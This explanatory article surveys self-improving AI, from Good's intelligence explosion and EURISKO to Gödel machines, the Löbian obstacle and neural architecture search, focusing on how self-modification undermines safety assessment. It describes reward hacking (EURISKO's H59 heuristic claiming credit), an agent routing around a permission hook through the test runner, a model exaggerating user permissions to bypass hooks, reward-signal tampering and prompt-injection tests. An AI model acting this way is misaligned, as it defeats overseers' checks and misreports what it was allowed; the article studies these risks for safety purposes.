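# Automated machine learning and self-improving AI: the existing methods and why each needs its own safety assessment

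## Self-improvement and safety assessment: the parts and the terms

A self-improving AI system takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its own output, where some scoring mechanism defines "better". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the term in roughly this way. The definition covers programs that search for better neural network designs, language models that train on text they wrote themselves, systems that rewrite the software around an unchanged model, and systems that carry out AI research from hypothesis to experiment. Developers decide whether a system is safe enough to release largely by testing it, and the results apply to the system as it was when tested. If the system later changes one of its own parts, some of those results may no longer hold.

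### The parts that can change

A coding agent is a program that receives a request such as "fix the failing login test", reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and repeats until they pass. The agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. The network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment.

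A model on its own cannot open a file or run a test. The scaffold, sometimes called the harness, is the software that turns the model into an agent. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists its contents as tools, context, memory, skills and executable code. A skill here is a stored procedure, usually written instructions with some code attached. Memory and skills belong to the scaffold but have their own row in the table below because they can change during ordinary use.

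| Part | In the coding agent | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Arrangement of the network's layers | A search program finds a faster layout |
| Weights | Numbers inside the model | Developers train the model on its successful repairs |
| Training data | Code and transcripts for the next training run | The agent writes new practice problems |
| Scaffold | Instructions, tools and control code | The agent adds a tool for searching files |
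| Memory and skills | Notes and procedures that outlast a task | The agent saves a method for repairing a database |
| Evaluator | Test suite or scoring model | A new scoring model replaces the old one |
| Improvement procedure | Program that proposes and admits changes | New skills need one success instead of three |

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the running agent to a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights, Σ for the scaffold and t for time. The pair leaves out temporary working state, such as a half-finished plan, because the agent normally discards it when the task ends. Scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, which take more computing power and affect the model's behaviour globally. A method that changes only Σ works with a frozen model, meaning that θ stays constant.

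As Ren and colleagues point out, an agent can store the same skill in its weights or outside them, as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry or a piece of control code. An inspector who knows that an agent has learned to repair databases therefore does not know where to look for that skill.

### The improvement loop

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for one round of improvement. Sₜ is the system's lasting state at round t: its weights, its stored memories, skills and tools, and the underlying hardware and execution environment. Each round has four steps.

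1. An updater, Uₜ, uses the current state and recent experience, Xₜ, to propose a set of candidate changes, Dₜ.
2. An evaluator, Jₜ, scores the candidates.
3. A selection rule picks one of them, Δₜ.
4. The system applies the chosen change, which gives the next state: Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ).

Suppose the agent's logs show that it often runs the entire test suite when a single test would do. The updater, which may be the same language model with different instructions, proposes three edits to the scaffold. The evaluator tests each edited agent on the same hundred tasks, and the selection rule keeps the edit whose agent solves the most. From the next round on, the edited agent does the work and may also propose the next edits. The updater's search space is the set of changes it can propose. For example, if it can edit only instructions, new weights are outside its search space.

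The notation does not imply that Sₜ₊₁ is safer than Sₜ, and selection can increase risk even when the proposals are no more dangerous than before. In an example from Gong and colleagues, two equally weighted candidates have harmful-action rates of 0.10 and 0.30, an average of 0.20. If the rule always keeps the second, perhaps because it finishes more tasks, the rate becomes 0.30, so selection has added ten percentage points of risk. In general, the added risk is Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ, where Σ means a sum, rₖ is the risk of candidate k, qₖ is its share among the proposals and pₖ is its share after selection. A developer can calculate this only by keeping the rejected candidates and testing them too.

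*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence that a candidate change is safe and authorised, separate from its usefulness score, before the system commits it. A high score shows that the change helped on the tasks at hand, but not that the agent may reuse it more widely.

### Persistence, scope and control of the loop

Gong and colleagues define three properties that distinguish most of the methods in this field. Persistence is how long a change lasts, from a single task to all later versions. Mutable scope is how much of the system can change, which may be only its answers or also its stored skills, weights, evaluator and updater. Loop closure is how much of the self-improvement loop runs without outside intervention. A system can rank high on one property and low on another. For example, an agent might rewrite its memory without human review but be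 unable to change its evaluator.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, count an improvement as persistent only when it changes something the agent reuses, such as its weights or its scaffold. If the coding agent only corrects its own draft, the improvement is not persistent, even if the user keeps the corrected file for years, because the agent is the same as before.

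Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish three degrees of loop closure. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the results and control release. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, from 2024 to 2026, describe systems with a human on the loop. They sampled only public papers, so the survey probably under-represents the most advanced work inside companies.

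The same survey separates bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. A bounded system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, so anyone can compare its early and late versions on the same scale. An open-ended system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, so there is no fixed scale for comparing its versions.

Authors disagree about what "recursive" should mean. Zhou and colleagues apply it to any system that keeps its modifications and uses the revised version for further work and further modification. Liu and colleagues also require the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to improve, so that the improved system is better at making the next improvement. This stricter sense is more useful for safety. A coding agent may solve more tasks each month while a fixed program written by people produces every update, and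 its rising scores don't show whether it has become better at improving itself.

### How far to trust an evaluator

Every loop relies on an evaluator instead of human judgement, and evaluators differ greatly in reliability. Chen, Wang and Qu rank them in four levels.

Formal verifiers are at the top. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules, so a loop can run for thousands of rounds without accepting a false proof. The rules of Go similarly settle who has won a game. Tests, compilers and benchmarks come next. They are reliable on the cases they contain but can pass a program that fails elsewhere. Judges, which are models that grade the work of other models, are third. Early studies found that judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output. A model's opinion of its own work, including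 its confidence in an answer, is at the bottom.

The lower levels are more exposed to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the evaluator was meant to measure. At the bottom level, the model also shares weights with its evaluator, so the two have the same blind spots. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round restored progress. Chen, Wang and Qu also find that the strongest self-improvement demonstrated in the literature occurs in systems with the strongest evaluators, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern and have not measured it.

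The ranking concerns how well an evaluator checks a given target, but the target may not include safety. A test suite can reliably confirm that a login page works and still pass a repair that broke an access rule. A strong evaluator makes a loop more effective, but it makes the loop safer only if the check includes the safety requirement.

### What a safety assessment covers

A safety assessment is the set of tests and arguments a developer relies on to call a system safe enough to use or release. The developer usually examines one fixed system and applies the results to the system in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a current example. The two products have the same weights but different safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results come from the final snapshots (the last checkpoints of training).

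The software around the weights also affects the result. In one test, Anthropic placed hostile instructions in web pages and screens that a browsing agent would read, across 110 scenarios. The attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without added safeguards and never with the strongest safeguards on. Most of the successful attacks came in sessions where the product had routed the request to an older model. An assessment of the weights alone would have missed the effects of the safeguards and the routing.

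A test result may not predict how a system performs in real use, even if the system stays the same. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that current evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance. Self-improvement adds the difficulty that a system can change itself after it is tested. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses "evidence currency" for the assumption that a passed test remains informative until someone formally changes the system. Developers protect this assumption by freezing the model, controlling versions and retesting after defined changes. But an agent that writes to its own memory can change its behaviour without a new release, and nothing in usual practice would then trigger a new test.

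According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), an update reopens only the parts of the safety argument whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. If the weights change, for example, assessors need new evidence about the model's outputs but may be able to reuse the task definitions and scoring rules. *R-BED* (2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence a period of validity and a list of dependencies, and reviewing it when the period ends or a dependency changes. For a self-improving agent, that list would have to include its memory, skill library and improvement procedure, which it may alter many times a day.

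Four questions therefore apply to any method of self-improvement:

1. What changes, and where does the system store the change?
2. Who or what judges the change?
3. What can the system not change?
4. When does the last assessment stop applying?

Access rights largely determine what a system cannot change. Gong and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could be allowed to propose new skills but not to edit its security tests or extend its own permissions. They think the power to approve a new evaluator or updater should stay with an authority that the proposed change cannot replace. They would also assess individual updates, sequences of updates and the systems that descend from them.

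### One workaround, stored in three places

Suppose the coding agent needs to edit a configuration file, but a permission hook (a check that the scaffold runs before each action) blocks it. The agent finds that the test runner can write to the same folder without triggering the check, and makes the edit that way. The tests pass, and an evaluator that scores only task completion gives the agent full marks. Gong and colleagues use an example like this, and similar behaviour occurs in practice. In its internal monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 getting around broken permission hooks, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had allowed. These and related cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal.

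If the agent retains nothing about the workaround after the task ends, the only traces are the edited file and the session log. An inspector can read the log and restore the file. The agent itself is unchanged, so the developer's assessment applies as well as it did before. But the developer may have missed the problem in that assessment, and the same model in the same scaffold could find the workaround again.

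If the agent saves the workaround as a skill, the behaviour outlasts the task. The stored version may be a general recipe for "repairing configuration errors" that doesn't mention the refused permission, and later tasks can call it without retrieving the original episode. A reviewer can still inspect the skill fairly easily, because it is readable text and code, and can compare today's library with last week's. Removing the behaviour is harder than deleting one file, because other skills may have copied the recipe, and deleting everything that depends on it could also discard useful work. Gong and colleagues propose testing such cases by removing the original source, keeping the rest of the evolved system and measuring the remaining risk. The tester then repairs the system and lets it resume learning to see whether the behaviour returns. Because the agent's skills have changed, the earlier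 tests no longer describe it, though they still describe the frozen model.

Training can also carry the workaround into the weights. Because the session earned a high score, a developer who collects successful sessions as training data may include it. After training, there is no recipe to read, and the effect may be spread across many weights and appear in tasks unlike the original one. Inspectors must rely mainly on behaviour, for instance by running the same permission tests on each saved checkpoint to see when the violations begin. Deleting the session from the training data does not change the trained model. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and lose the other gains from training, or train the model again to suppress the behaviour, which may damage other abilities or leave part of the problem in place. Models trained on this model's output may also have inherited the habit.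 The new checkpoint needs its own assessment, including on tasks unrelated to configuration files.

The agent could also change the improvement procedure. Gong and colleagues compare an unsafe skill with a revised admission rule that lets new skills skip the security check. The unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, while the revised rule can affect many later updates. Safety tests designed for the old procedure may not cover the candidates that the new one produces.

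## 1965–2016: theories of programs that rewrite themselves

### Good's intelligence explosion

The first arguments about self-improving machines came decades before any program that could have tested them. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Good (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's conclusion that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Later authors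 often leave out that condition.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as three premises: there will be AI of human level, soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and that AI will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop the research.

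The last premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. But if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever and the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The thesis would also fail if intelligence had an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems were not better designers. Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, later recast the argument as a question about the returns on reinvested cognitive work. Researchers now try to estimate whether AI research could accelerate without more computing power.

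Chalmers also shows that the argument applies to any capacity that makes a system better at building systems with more of that capacity, not just to general intelligence. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. Other abilities will grow with programming ability only if they correlate with it, so the argument gives no reason to expect that a system will become safer as it becomes a better programmer.

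### EURISKO and the heuristic that took the credit

Good described no mechanism, but Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began work on one in 1976. His *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that looked for new ideas by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as the mathematical concepts or ship designs it worked on, so one heuristic could edit another. Each entry had a worth score from 0 to 1,000 that rose or fell with its results.

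In one run, EURISKO generalised a successful heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It then recorded how well those rules worked and kept two of them.

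EURISKO's best-known success was in a science-fiction wargame in which players design fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981 and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Most opponents in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, while EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them carrying many small missile weapons. Some of its designs exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, and the first hit left enough people to run the ship. Lenat had no objection to loopholes because he wanted to win the game, but the same behaviour would have been reward hacking if he had wanted designs for real ships.

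A heuristic named H59 exploited EURISKO's scoring. H59's worth climbed to 999, and Lenat at first could not see why. He found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat put there. He eventually added a small layer of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

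EURISKO was also less autonomous than its results suggest. Lenat checked its work about every 12 hours of running time, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and the program 40%. As Ren and colleagues report, Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that such systems depended on their users as external evaluators. Lenat had hoped that EURISKO would improve its own control code, but its attempts always introduced bugs.

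### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's later proposal, *Gödel Machines* (2003), replaces both the human reviewer and the running score with mathematical proof. It describes a program that may rewrite any of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with initial software, p(1), which has two main parts. A problem solver, e(1), acts in the world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful rewrites. The usual goal is to maximise the utility u, the expected sum of rewards from the present until the machine stops running. Rewards are numbers the machine receives as input.

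The proof searcher reasons from a set of axioms, 𝒜, which p(1) also contains:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step of computation changes the machine's memory | The instruction counter rises by one unless there is a jump |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of computing and acting | A certain input adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | What is known about how the world responds | Inputs follow some computable probability distribution |
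| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and operations on text | The standard laws of probability |
| Initial state | The starting contents of memory, including p(1) | Bits 7 to 9 begin as 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | Maximise expected total reward |

The machine's description of its own software is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

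The searcher looks for proofs by testing short programs that generate them, called proof techniques, rather than by listing proofs one by one. It gives more running time to techniques with a higher prior probability. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observed fact about memory, so it cannot insert a false step if the axioms are true. A technique can also write a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would carry out a rewrite.

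The machine runs *switchprog* only after proving a target theorem of this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here s(t₁) is the machine's state at a moment t₁ in the near future, Env(t₁) is the state of the environment, and ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". The left side is the utility of running *switchprog* at t₁, and the right side is the utility of keeping the current software and continuing to search. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine checks that t₁ has not passed, sets the bit to 1 and runs *switchprog*, which may replace the problem solver, the axioms or the proof searcher itself.

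Proving that a rewrite is worthwhile does not always require calculating exactly how much reward it will bring. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the proof may be easy.

Schmidhuber calls each such rewrite globally optimal. The right side of the inequality includes every better rewrite that the current searcher might find if it kept looking, so a proof of the theorem shows that switching now is better than waiting. The comparison also includes the effects of later rewrites on utility, which guards against accepting a small improvement that prevents a larger one later. The result is relative to the stated utility, the axioms and the initial searcher, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent, so the new program may still not be the best possible one.

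### Safety as a matter of proof

If the utility function fully expressed what developers mean by safe and useful behaviour, and the axioms were true, developers could assess the machine once, before starting it. The machine could later change almost all of its software, but only in ways it had proved better by the original standard, so the assessment would still hold after rewrites.

However, the guarantee is about expected utility, so a safety requirement counts only to the extent that the utility function includes it. If the function gives output enough weight, a rewrite that greatly increases output and slightly increases the chance of an accident satisfies the target theorem. Developers who want an absolute limit on accidents have to write it into the utility function or require a separate proof.

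Proofs about realistic rewrites are also hard to obtain. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, but replies that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". Engineers, however, regularly adopt changes they have tested but not proved useful. To prove that a retrained language model will handle permissions better, a coding agent would need true axioms about its users, the programs it works with and the behaviour of billions of weights. A stronger theorem prover would find proofs faster but would not supply those axioms. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine and that large practical obstacles remained. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their rewrites instead of proving them useful.

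### When an agent keeps its goal

A Gödel machine can rewrite all of its own code, including its utility function. Schmidhuber argues that it would replace that function only if it could prove that the new one was better according to the old one. It would not switch merely because large rewards were easier to get under the new one.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) examines when this kind of protection works by comparing agents that evaluate the future in different ways. An agent that scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then gains by adopting one that gives every outcome the highest score. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification may change its goal by accident. An agent that predicts those effects and scores them with its current utility function has no incentive to change its goal.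 The result applies to perfectly rational agents, so it does not show that a trained system that makes mistaken predictions would keep its goal.

An agent can also keep its goal and tamper with the signal that measures success. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) considered agents offered maximum reward in exchange for replacing their code with a trivial program, an offer that a reward-maximising agent accepts. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), they gave agents a device for altering their own observations and argued that a reward-maximising agent would use it to feed itself high rewards. A knowledge-seeking agent would not, because it would learn nothing about the world from invented observations.

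The Gödel machine has the same weakness when its utility is the sum of its reward inputs. Schmidhuber notes that if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If taking control of the reward input would raise the sum, a valid proof of this would authorise a rewrite that does so. The rewrite would leave the machine's utility function unchanged, but maximising that function would no longer achieve what the developers intended.

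### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even with a perfect utility function, an agent that relies on proof has trouble approving a successor as capable as itself. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T and builds a successor only if T proves that the successor's actions are safe. The successor also uses T, and takes an action only if T proves that action safe. The first agent cannot predict every proof its successor will find, so it needs the general principle that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

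Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that if a theory T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", then T proves P. If T proved □P → P for every statement P, an agent using T could therefore prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the three conditions on □ that lead to the theorem. If T proves a statement, it also proves that it proves it (necessitation). If T proves □(P → Q), it can pass from □P to □Q (axiom K). And T proves □P → □□P (axiom 4). The derivation also uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability, so that T proves L ↔ (□L → P). Assume that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of the following:

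1. □L → □(□L → P), from the definition of L, necessitation and axiom K.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), from step 1 and axiom K.
3. □L → □P, from step 2 and axiom 4.
4. □L → P, from step 3 and the assumption.
5. L, because step 4 is what L says.
6. □L, from step 5 and necessitation.
7. P, from steps 4 and 6.

Writers on AI safety call this the Löbian obstacle. A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound, so an agent could build successors with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites that already have a proof, but the obstacle makes such proofs harder to find when the benefit of a rewrite depends on trusting the new version's reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that a self-modifying machine cannot even affirm the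 soundness of the reasoning it used before the change.

### Replies and later work

The same 2013 paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Lenat had set a similar limit to stop H59, though for a practical reason. Such limits make trust easier to establish but give up the Gödel machine's freedom to change everything.

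Other authors change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences. It offers two alternatives that avoid Löb's theorem and, according to the paper, still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

Probabilistic reasoning may avoid the problem without a new logic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies estimators that revise their estimates as new arguments arrive. Evidence that a good argument exists could change an estimate before anyone has found the argument. According to the paper, an estimator could plausibly trust itself in this way, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, but the paper does not prove that one can.

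Researchers use "tiling" for the property that a self-modifying agent needs here. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description on the Alignment Forum, a set of properties tiles if its presence in both an agent and its successor guarantees that self-modification will not change those properties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but Armstrong did not show that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. These results concern idealised agents and do not provide a method for checking a language model.

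An agent that proves each change useful can still lose its ability to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that accept a rewrite when they can prove that it raises utility immediately. In their example, a learner fits curves to data and may switch to more complex curves whenever its utility rises. If complexity can grow without limit, the learner eventually has so many curves to choose from that a good fit to its data no longer shows that it will do well on new cases. Under standard assumptions, including data drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the learner keeps its general guarantee of learning exactly when the whole set of models it could reach has bounded complexity.

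This differs from Schmidhuber's proposal, whose target theorem counts all future utility, and is closer to systems that accept whatever improves the next test score. Wang and colleagues propose that every rewrite must improve results on separate validation data by a set margin and stay under a complexity limit that depends on the amount of training data. Both checks are much easier than a proof about the agent's entire future, but they protect statistical performance and do not test whether the agent's goal is safe.

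## From 2012: automated machine learning and architecture search

The first programs to automate parts of AI design in practice relied on measurement rather than proof, which the Gödel machine had used. Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses a search program to make choices that engineers otherwise make by hand, such as how many layers a network has or how its weights change during training. The program trains a network for each candidate choice, scores it on a validation set (examples the network did not train on) and keeps the one with the best score.

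### Searching for settings

The simplest choices are hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before training begins. One is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Ten settings with five values each give almost ten million combinations, and testing just one can take hours.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next test. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score, f(x), of any untested combination of settings, x, and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tests the combination with the highest expected improvement, E[max(0, f(x) − f*)], where f* is the best score so far. A combination can rank high because its predicted score is good or because the prediction is very uncertain. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, tuned an image-recognition network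 this way and got better results than a human expert had.

Early stopping reduces the computation needed to test each candidate. *Hyperband*, by Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), trains many candidates briefly and continues with only the best. In one version, it trains 81 candidates for one pass through the data, then the best 27 for three passes, the best nine for nine, the best three for 27 and the best one for 81. Even if every stage starts training afresh, this takes 405 passes, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 candidates in full. This process may drop a candidate that starts slowly but would finish well, so Hyperband also runs versions that start with fewer candidates and train them for longer in the first stage.

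### A network that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) extended the search to the architecture itself. They wrote each architecture as a string of symbols and trained a second network, the controller, to produce strings that described good architectures. For each layer, the controller chose the number of filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) and their height and width, with four options for each of these three settings. Even without optional connections between distant layers, a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵ possible designs, or about 10²⁷.

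The controller's choices have probabilities, and training changes them in four steps:

1. The controller samples a batch of m architectures.
2. The program trains each one on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
3. It measures each network's accuracy on 5,000 other images and turns the result into a reward, Rₖ.
4. It adjusts the controller's weights, θ, in the direction (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ)(Rₖ − b).

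Here aₜ is the controller's t-th choice and b is a running average of earlier rewards. The update makes an architecture's choices more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 architectures. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks. After some further tuning, the best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, slightly more than the 3.46% for the best hand-designed network in their comparison. Zoph and Le used the test images only once, on the network that had scored highest on the validation set.

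### Cheaper searches: evolution, weight sharing and DARTS

Evolutionary search keeps a population of architectures and needs no controller. It copies a good architecture with a small random change, trains the copy and adds it to the population. Regularised evolution, which Real and colleagues introduced in 2018, then removes the oldest member rather than the worst, so a design that scored well by luck cannot stay indefinitely.

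Most of the computation goes into training every candidate from scratch. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network that contains all the candidates as parts. To score a candidate, the program switches off the rest of the network and uses the weights already there. The score is approximate because the shared weights were trained for many designs at once.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, went further and turned the choice of architecture into a set of adjustable numbers. Their search looks for a cell, a small block that the final network repeats many times. Each connection in the cell could carry one of eight operations, including "no connection". During the search, the connection carries a weighted mixture of all eight:

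ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] o(x)

The numbers α say how much each operation o contributes. The search now has two levels, with the architecture α on the outside and the network's weights w on the inside:

minimise L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) = argmin_w L_train(w, α)

In words, the search wants the architecture with the lowest error on the validation data, L_val, when its weights are the ones that minimise the error on the training data, L_train. Solving the inner problem in full for every small change in α would be far too slow. DARTS instead takes one imaginary training step of size ξ and asks how α affects the validation error after it:

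∇_α L_val(w − ξ∇_w L_train(w, α), α)

The program alternates between changing α this way and training w as usual. At the end, it keeps the strongest operations, discards the weights and trains the resulting network from scratch.

A toy problem from the paper shows why the imaginary step matters. The training error is (w − α)², so the best weight is always w = α. The validation error is αw − 2α + 1, which equals (α − 1)² at that weight, so the right answer is α = 1, with an error of 0. If the search ignores the effect of α on w, the gradient for α is w − 2, and α and w both settle at 2, where the validation error is 1. With ξ = 0.5, the search settles at α = 1. For real networks, Liu, Simonyan and Yang knew of no guarantee that the procedure converges.

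The figures below are for CIFAR-10. A GPU-day is one GPU running for a day.

| Search method | Cost of search | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, 2016 | 800 GPUs for two weeks | 3.65% |
| Controller that designs cells, 2018 | 2,000 GPU-days | 2.65% |
| Regularised evolution, 2018 | 3,150 GPU-days | 2.55% |
| Weight sharing (ENAS), 2018 | 0.5 GPU-days | 2.89% |
| DARTS, 2018 | A few GPU-days | 2.76% |

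The 2018 networks also trained on images with random patches masked out, which lowers the error by itself, so not all of the gains since 2016 came from the search methods.

### Searching for the learning rule

All these methods keep the learning rule fixed. The usual rule is gradient descent, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ, where η is the learning rate and gₜ is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The idea of learning the rule itself is old. As Ren and colleagues recount, Schmidhuber proposed evolving learning procedures in 1987, and Bengio and colleagues gave a learning rule adjustable parameters in 1991.

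A learned optimiser replaces the gradient-descent update −ηgₜ with the output of a small neural network, m(gₜ, hₜ; φ), where hₜ is the network's memory of earlier steps and φ its weights. An outer training process adjusts φ so that networks trained with the optimiser reach low error. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues produced optimisers that beat standard hand-designed optimisers on tasks like those they had trained on. One of them failed on networks that used a different activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input.

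*AutoML-Zero*, by Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations. Each program had three functions: one to set up memory, one to predict and one to learn. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, and then known refinements such as averaging the weights over time. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, credit this approach with avoiding a predefined space of architectures, but say it requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

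In 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues published *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* in *Nature*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. The learning rule they discovered is a neural network that reads an agent's recent experience and sets targets for the agent's next predictions and actions. Many agents learned with the rule in many environments, while an outer process adjusted the rule to increase their rewards. The final rule outperformed hand-designed rules on the standard set of 57 Atari games and also worked well in environments not used to discover it.

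### Language models that propose architectures

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that uses language models to search for better forms of linear attention by inventing designs and writing their code. A standard language model compares each new word with every earlier one, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size, and designers must decide what it stores and overwrites.

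In each cycle, a language model reads the results of earlier designs and notes from about 100 research papers, proposes a new design and writes the code. The system trains the network, and another model analyses the outcome for use in later cycles. Each design's score averages its improvement in loss (prediction error), its improvement on benchmarks, and a judge's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance. Because the formula limits the two improvement terms, the judge's rating counts for more late in the search.

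Xu and colleagues expected reward hacking and added checks against it. The system discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline, since such a network probably has access to the words it is supposed to predict. Before advancing a design, the system also checks that changing later words does not affect the network's state at earlier ones.

ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on small networks, and 1,350 of the designs beat the baseline, a human design called DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 at a larger size and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, another human design.

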